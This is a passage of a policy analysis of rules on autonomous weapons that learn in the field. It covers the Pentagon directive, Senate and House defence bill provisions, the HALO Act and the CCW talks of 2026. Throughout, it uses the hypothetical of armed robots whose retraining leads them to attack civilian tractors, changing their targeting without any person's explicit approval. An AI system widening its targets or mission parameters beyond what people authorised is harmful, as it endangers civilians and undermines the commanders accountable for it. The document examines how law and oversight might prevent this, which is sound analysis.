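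Combat can show whether a drone hits what it attacks. It is weaker evidence that the drone chooses the right targets, because people may not go back to count the tractors it hit by mistake. West and Strasiser also want each theatre to choose its own mix of systems. If the theatres trained their own versions of the software, a clean record in the Pacific would be weak evidence about the version used in Europe.

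Army guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding, by fiscal 2028, of autonomous artillery and other fires, combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and resupply boats, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Directive 3000.09 would cover armed combat vehicles but not unarmed boats, even if soldiers taught both to navigate the same way.

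The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November under which the Pentagon would send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operational by 1 October. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. According to National Law Review, however, the president can create one under an existing statute and then notify Congress, although the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. National Law Review's reading seems more likely to be right, since it cites the statute and the example of Space Command in 2019. The memo also assumes that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

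Money is another obstacle. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* in October that the start-up funds were to come from a separate budget bill whose passage was in doubt.

### What the Senate committee would put into law

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The draft's rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority agreed to include. They also borrow from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the purpose of Kelly's bill as keeping human authority over lethal force.

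The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added requirements that make it more specific. The table lists the main provisions, as Liang summarises them, and their likely effect on a weapon that learns from its operators.

| Senate provision | Likely effect on a weapon that learns |
|---|---|
| Operators must be able to supervise the weapon | Someone could watch it, but might not know what the last lesson changed |
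| Operators must be able to intervene or end an attack | An operator could stop a bad attack, but the weapon would start the next one with the same policy |
| A fail-safe must allow manual control | Engineers would have to decide whether the weapon learns from these takeovers |
| The weapon must give its controllers adequate monitoring data | The data could include the version number and its known faults |
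| The department must keep records of target selection data and logic | Investigators could trace a flag, and perhaps the lessons behind it |
| The senior review becomes law | The department could not abolish the review by rewriting the directive |
| The law sets criteria for testing | Testers would have a legal basis for demanding evidence about an updated version |
| The department must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | One unit could learn about a fault that another unit found in the same version |
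| The Pentagon must study whether AI erodes essential skills | The Army could find out whether it is losing the soldiers who are able to teach |
| AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | The ban would apply whether or not the system learns |

What the records provision requires depends on what counts as "logic". If the department could comply by storing a confidence score with each flag, instead of a working copy of the version and its lessons, its record of the tractor attack would explain almost nothing.

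The repository could be the most valuable provision for learning weapons if near misses include the flags that operators refuse. In the earlier example, the 12 robots wrongly flag 4.8 civilian vehicles a day, and operators refuse 98% of those flags. The repository would receive about 141 near misses a month, or 49 for every wrongful attack, so a fault could show up long before it killed anyone. Operators would be unlikely to report that many refusals by hand, so the software would have to do it automatically.

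The study of skills, which Kelly proposed with the Republican Tom Cotton, also matters for taught robots. If robots follow covered routes for soldiers, the soldiers get less practice at finding such routes. After some years, a unit might have no sergeant who could teach the next robot well or notice that the current one had learned badly.

### The HALO Act and the House version

On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a stricter competing bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (U.S. Senate, 2026). It comes closest to regulating learning directly. Designers would have to set limits on a weapon's actions, targets, area and time of use, "which the system may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization".

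This clause could miss a change like the one involving the sergeant's tractors. The robots' written limit is still "military vehicles" after the update, so they haven't expanded it, but they have learned to classify tractors as military vehicles. To catch this, the department would have to define a weapon's targets by what it attacks in tests instead of by the label in its orders. It would also have to decide who can give explicit authorisation. An official who approves an update after seeing its test results might qualify, but a sergeant who marks vehicles on a screen probably shouldn't.

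The act has other provisions that would affect taught weapons:

- If an uncrewed weapon lost its radio link, it could engage only targets that an operator had already selected. It couldn't act alone on anything it had just learned, but it would also lose the ability that makes autonomy attractive when the enemy is jamming.
- The department would have to monitor each weapon for changes that call for a new legal review as well as new tests. The directive's monitoring rule mentions only tests.
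- One officer would be accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much the AI contributed. The act defines this person as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. This would keep the blame from settling on the operator, but the officer might be a general who has never heard of the sergeant's 20 runs.

Its definitions also overlap. A weapon counts as autonomous if it can identify, select "or" engage targets without further intervention, whereas the Pentagon's definition requires it to select "and" engage them. Under a literal reading, an armed robot that only flags vehicles would be both autonomous and semi-autonomous.

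The House committee's shorter version instead instructs the Pentagon to revise its own directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate text. This would guarantee very little for a learning weapon, because the department could mention updates to the weapon in the new directive and still let units decide which ones to test.

### Speed and testing

The Pentagon and the Senate committee agree that the United States should use more autonomous weapons. The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its members evidently think wide use is compatible with rules set in law. They disagree mainly about who writes the rules and how easily the Pentagon can change them.

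The Pentagon's main evidence for moving fast is the war in Ukraine, where drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties, according to one estimate that The Straits Times cites. This strongly supports buying drones, but it gives much weaker support to weapons that select their own targets or learn in the field, because people still pilot many of Ukraine's drones remotely.

Critics want firmer limits. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for the final bill to include safeguards for safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* reports that Human Rights Watch has warned that autonomous weapons could leave gaps in accountability when attacks go wrong. Records kept under the Senate's provision could show who taught, approved and operated a weapon, but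 they wouldn't make any of those people guilty of a crime.

Both the directive and the Senate bill also rely on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent testing office. Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If the number of updates it oversees then doubled, it would have a sixth as much money for each. The number of tests might not fall as far, because the armed services do much of the testing themselves. But an independent office matters most when the services are rushing to field something. The Senate bill could also weaken the independence of testing. According to National Law Review, it would create a robotics command similar to Hegseth's and give it authority over operational testing. The command responsible for using the machines would then also help to judge whether they were ready.

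### The defence bill in December 2026

The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026), the Senate version has been stuck since 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46. Staff from the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise instead. Eastland reported in early December that leaders could release the compromise within days (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

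It was not yet clear whether negotiators had kept the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons. The robotics command seemed at risk of being dropped, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts from the chairman of the House committee. Dropping the command would not necessarily affect the weapons rules, which are in separate provisions.

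If Congress doesn't pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then write the next bill. Reed, whose bill supplied most of the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

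## What have states agreed internationally about weapons that learn?

Governments have spent more than a decade in Geneva trying to agree on international rules for autonomous weapons, and in September 2026 they adopted their first detailed text. It isn't binding, and it covers only weapons, so it doesn't limit how soldiers may teach an unarmed supply robot.

### The convention and its expert group

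The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any state can block a proposal, but this rule also keeps the big military powers in the talks because nobody can outvote them.

In 2016 the parties set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. The group met formally for 30 days over the three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft known as the rolling text.

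### The clause on machine learning

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, lists five measures states should take to ensure human judgement and control. One is to ensure that a weapon can't "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This is the draft's only mention of machine learning. The measure was a recommendation rather than a duty, and the group had agreed that no part of the text was final until all of it was agreed.

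The draft does not define mission parameters. The most likely candidates are the four ways to limit an operation mentioned in the preceding measure: types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. Suppose a commander sends an armed robot to attack up to three military vehicles in the next hour, inside a square two kilometres on a side. The hour, the square and the limit of three are clearly parameters. It is less clear whether the robot's learned rule for recognising a military vehicle is one too. The draft refers elsewhere to "parameters of the target(s)", and a lawyer could argue that the drafters used two phrases because they meant two things. The clause would then stop the robot from extending its hour but not from changing what it counts as a military vehicle. However, the inclusion of target types among the limits on an operation supports the opposite reading.

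The word "significantly" allows some changes without setting a limit on their size. If the robot lengthened each side of its square by 5%, the area would grow from 4 to 4.41 square kilometres. The added land might contain only fields or include a village. Judging the change by its consequences would distinguish these cases, but the robot would need to know about the village before it could tell that it needed permission. A ban on every change would be easier to test, but few armies would accept a rule that stopped a drone from leaving its area for a minute to dodge a missile.

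It is also unclear what a person must do for the change to count as having human intervention. If any human act is enough, the sergeant's 20 runs, the technician's retraining and the official's approval all qualify, even if none of the three people knew the robots would start flagging tractors. A soldier's grabbing the controls to avoid a ditch would qualify too. On a stricter reading, someone must know about the particular change and accept it before the weapon acts on it.

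The draft's definition of an autonomous weapon gives the stricter reading some support. Under it, a weapon can operate without human intervention even though an operator has set the parameters of its targets. If describing the targets in advance isn't intervention, marking some vehicles a month earlier hardly seems to be. But the definition only concerns intervention while the weapon is identifying, selecting and engaging a target. The machine learning clause has no such limit, so the definition doesn't settle how to read it.

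Real-time learning presumably means learning during a mission. The word "including" means the clause also covers other changes a weapon makes to itself, such as overnight. But the clause would barely affect the retraining that armed forces are known to do today, because engineers make those changes. The AUKUS drones that gained new targets in flight come closest to what the clause covers, but they were on a surveillance trial.

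The clause also would not reliably cover the tractors because, like the limits in the HALO Act, it may apply only to the content of a weapon's orders.

### Reviewing modifications

Another provision in the December draft would cover the tractor case. Under it, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or the weapon's anticipated effects. This suits learning better because it depends on what the weapon does after the change, however its orders describe the target and whoever made the change. Its weakness is that the draft does not explicitly require the review to finish before soldiers use the modified weapon.

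If the 12 robots were armed and could attack by themselves, the two provisions might apply to them as follows.

| Change | Clause on mission parameters | Review of modifications |
|---|---|---|
| A robot follows a truck half a kilometre outside its area | Not allowed, if half a kilometre is significant | Not needed, because the robot works as before |
| A robot learns during a mission to recognise another model of tank | Depends on whether its orders name the models it may attack | Needed, if the impact on its targeting is significant |
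| Engineers retrain the robots overnight, and they begin to attack tractors | Probably allowed, because people did the retraining and the orders are the same | Needed |
| A driving lesson takes the robots past a busy market inside their area | Allowed | Arguably needed, because the anticipated effects are different |
| A robot updates its estimate of wheel grip on mud | Allowed | Not needed |

### Objections in early 2026

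In January the chair consulted the convention's observers, who include campaign groups and states that haven't joined. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some of them objected to the wording on machine learning, especially the word "significantly". A few also pointed out that AI systems change continuously, and wanted each modification to lead to new training and technical support. That could be more useful than a legal review to the soldier operating the seventh robot.

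Other observers complained that reviews, testing and training were only recommendations. In its March statement to the expert group, *Box IV* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots proposed deleting the words that set these measures apart from states' legal obligations. It wanted the whole text turned into a binding instrument.

Most of the argument at the March session was about human control in general. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the United States rejected the term and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations considered this too weak to protect civilians. It would be especially weak for a weapon that learns, because good faith concerns what a person honestly believes. An operator who doesn't know that the weapon was updated overnight can approve a bad target in good faith, although a duty of care might require the operator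 to ask what had changed.

The two sides had already argued about this in May 2025, when the United States held that IHL doesn't require human control as such. Britain agreed but replied that people can't comply with the law unless they can make informed judgements about these weapons and control their effects, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Britain's argument is stronger for weapons that learn, because commanders have to judge whether an attack would be lawful, and they can't do that with information about a version of the software that the robot no longer runs.

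### The text of September 2026

The group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September, and the clause on mission parameters changed again before and during it.

| Date | Rule on changes to mission parameters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | No significant change without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning | The rolling text |
| 1 September 2026 | Only a human can change the target and mission parameters | A campaign group's summary of the draft then under discussion |
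| 3 September | Apparently the same rule, with "material" as the measure of change | The chair's explanation of his new draft |
| 4 September | Autonomous functions are allowed within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier | Turkey's reading of paragraph 36(d), hours before adoption |

The summary of 1 September comes from Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The summary mentions target parameters as well as mission parameters, which suggests that the draft had moved towards covering what a weapon looks for. The entries for 3 and 4 September are based on machine-generated transcripts, which can contain errors.

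Turkey's statement in the United Nations transcript is good evidence that the group kept some rule on mission parameters, because Turkey would have had little reason to interpret a rule that the group had dropped. It doesn't show whether the group also kept the reference to real-time machine learning, or whether the final version uses the word "material". The authoritative wording is in the group's official report, which the United Nations disarmament office lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

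In den Bosch preferred "material" because he found terms such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The new word could be an improvement, because lawyers often call a fact material if it would have changed somebody's decision. By that test, adding 50 metres to the robot's area is material if the strip contains a school and the commander would have kept the robot away from it, while adding half a kilometre of empty marsh may not be. But the chair offered no such test, so two governments could still apply the word differently.

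Under Turkey's reading of the rule, a weapon may act alone within parameters that a person has authorised. Turkey gave navigation and self-protection as examples. This is reasonable for a drone that dodges a missile, but a state could set parameters so broad that the rule loses most of its effect. If a commander authorises attacks on "any military target in the region", the weapon can learn a great deal about targets without leaving its parameters.

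#### The definition and learned categories

The adopted definition also matters for weapons that learn because, as In den Bosch recorded, it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Training could therefore turn a machine into an autonomous weapon. Suppose an army buys a robot whose gun fires only at targets a soldier selects, and later training enables the robot to select and attack vehicles by itself. The robot would meet the definition from then on, even if soldiers still selected every target in practice.

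He also distinguished, much as the American directive does, between a particular formation, which people can select for a weapon, and a category, from which the system selects. The sergeant's marks therefore don't count as an operator's selection in Geneva either.

#### What the group cut

On 3 September, the chair tried to keep the terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability by defining each one for this setting, because some delegations said they had no agreed meaning in international humanitarian law (IHL). The group later dropped all four. Human Rights Watch reported that the final text also leaves out ethical considerations and refers only to IHL where earlier drafts covered international law more broadly.

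The phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both. According to the United Nations transcript, Greece told the meeting that it preferred the original order but could accept the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Without that clarification, a state might have claimed that a program that stops a robot at the edge of its area was enough control.

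For weapons that learn, the most harmful cut was the one to predictability. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep a requirement that a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions be adequately predictable and reliable. Under that requirement, a state could have been expected to show that its test results still applied to the version in use.

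Part of the protection seems to have survived elsewhere. The earlier draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires. On the last day, Turkey listed paragraph 32, which contained that prohibition, among those expressed as a "must". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair later told the convention's parties that the measures on reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A weapon that could learn without limit would fail both tests. A state that fielded the sergeant's update after a one-day winter trial would at least have to explain how it had anticipated the effects on farm roads in April.

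The fate of the separate provision on reviewing modifications is less clear. At the request of several states, the chair had earlier aligned the paragraph on legal reviews with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, according to another United Nations transcript. That article concerns "new" weapons, so a state could again argue that a retrained weapon isn't new.

### The Review Conference in November

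The September report went to the convention's Review Conference, which ran from 16 to 21 November, finishing a day late. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

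Some delegations refused the verb "negotiate", and the parties settled on "develop", according to the conference president. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes him from the Swiss broadcaster RTS, which broadcasts in French. The French verb *élaborer* can mean either "develop" or "elaborate", so the two reports probably describe the same word. The president said the next two years would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. A weapon that learns could fall into either group, depending on how far it can change without a person's approval.

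Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could focus on what it lacked, as campaigners mostly did. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to start in 2026. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

Over 40 states supported negotiations when the March session began, more than 70 did by the end of that week, and 76 did after the September session. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the convention. They made up 55% of its members, which is enough to win a vote but not to produce a consensus.

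### What each side wants for weapons that learn

China was the first major power to include learning in its definition of an unacceptable weapon. In a 2018 working paper, it described such weapons as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve. A weapon evolves, in this definition, when it learns by interacting with its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. China later contrasted these weapons with acceptable ones, which stay under human control and can be suspended at any time.

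The description closely matches the worry about learning, but it would ban very little because a weapon must have all five features to be covered. An army could avoid the category by adding an off switch. The 12 robots would be acceptable on this point even if they learned to attack tractors, since a soldier could stop them afterwards. At the preparatory meeting in September, China welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a new mandate that every party could accept. It didn't repeat the point about evolution in that short statement.

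The ICRC has called since 2021 for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC (2026) argues that even when an autonomous weapon doesn't learn, its user doesn't know exactly who or what it will hit, or when. This is because the weapon's surroundings and a general target profile trigger the strikes once a person has activated it. Learning adds to the uncertainty, because the user may no longer know what fits the profile.

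The ICRC also wants two limits that would reduce the harm from a bad lesson. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they wouldn't risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes. Under this limit, a sergeant couldn't legitimately teach an autonomous robot to attack pickup trucks, however many fighters drove them that month. The drawback is that an army couldn't use such weapons against an enemy who fights mainly from civilian vehicles.

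Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also want a binding treaty with these limits. Human Rights Watch's version of the clause would allow only a human to change a weapon's parameters, which would close the gap left by the word "significantly". But it shares the HALO Act's weakness, because it doesn't settle whether teaching a weapon to recognise new vehicles changes its parameters.

Russia opposes any new restrictions. In September its delegation said that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that nobody had given convincing reasons for preventive bans, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its own form. Under that approach, one army could require a person to approve every update while another let its weapons learn freely during missions, and both could claim to be keeping control.

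The United States makes similar arguments but puts more weight on context. It holds that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that a fixed standard would handicap its forces against enemies who ignore it. The Lieber Institute article on the American position gives the example of a system that shoots down drones, which may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition over a city. That is a good reason not to require the same amount of control for every weapon, but it is a weak argument against a rule on learned changes, because the United States already requires testing after changes to its own weapons. The article concludes that the flexible standard needs stronger safeguards, such as minimum review procedures and more explainable systems, or it could become a formality.

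Turkey agreed to the September report on the understanding that it created no new legal duties. Turkey isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, and it said that each state should conduct legal reviews only according to its own obligations. It also said the report should not require states to share source code or training data. Turkey exports armed drones, so it has commercial reasons to want this. But the sergeant's runs are training data, so if a foreign buyer's robot killed a farmer, the buyer's investigators might never see them.

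States that want a treaty think national rules will diverge. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and said that another round of open-ended discussion wouldn't resolve the questions the expert group had left open. Pakistan had argued in March that a safeguard should be judged by whether it deals with new problems, regardless of whether its wording already appears in IHL. This directly answers the American objection, and the answer is fair for learning weapons because states wrote most of IHL for weapons that stay the same after delivery.

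These states could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Governments did this to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW's consensus rule had frustrated efforts on both. Russia said in September that taking autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive. A separate treaty could be stricter about learning than anything the CCW is likely to produce, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties.
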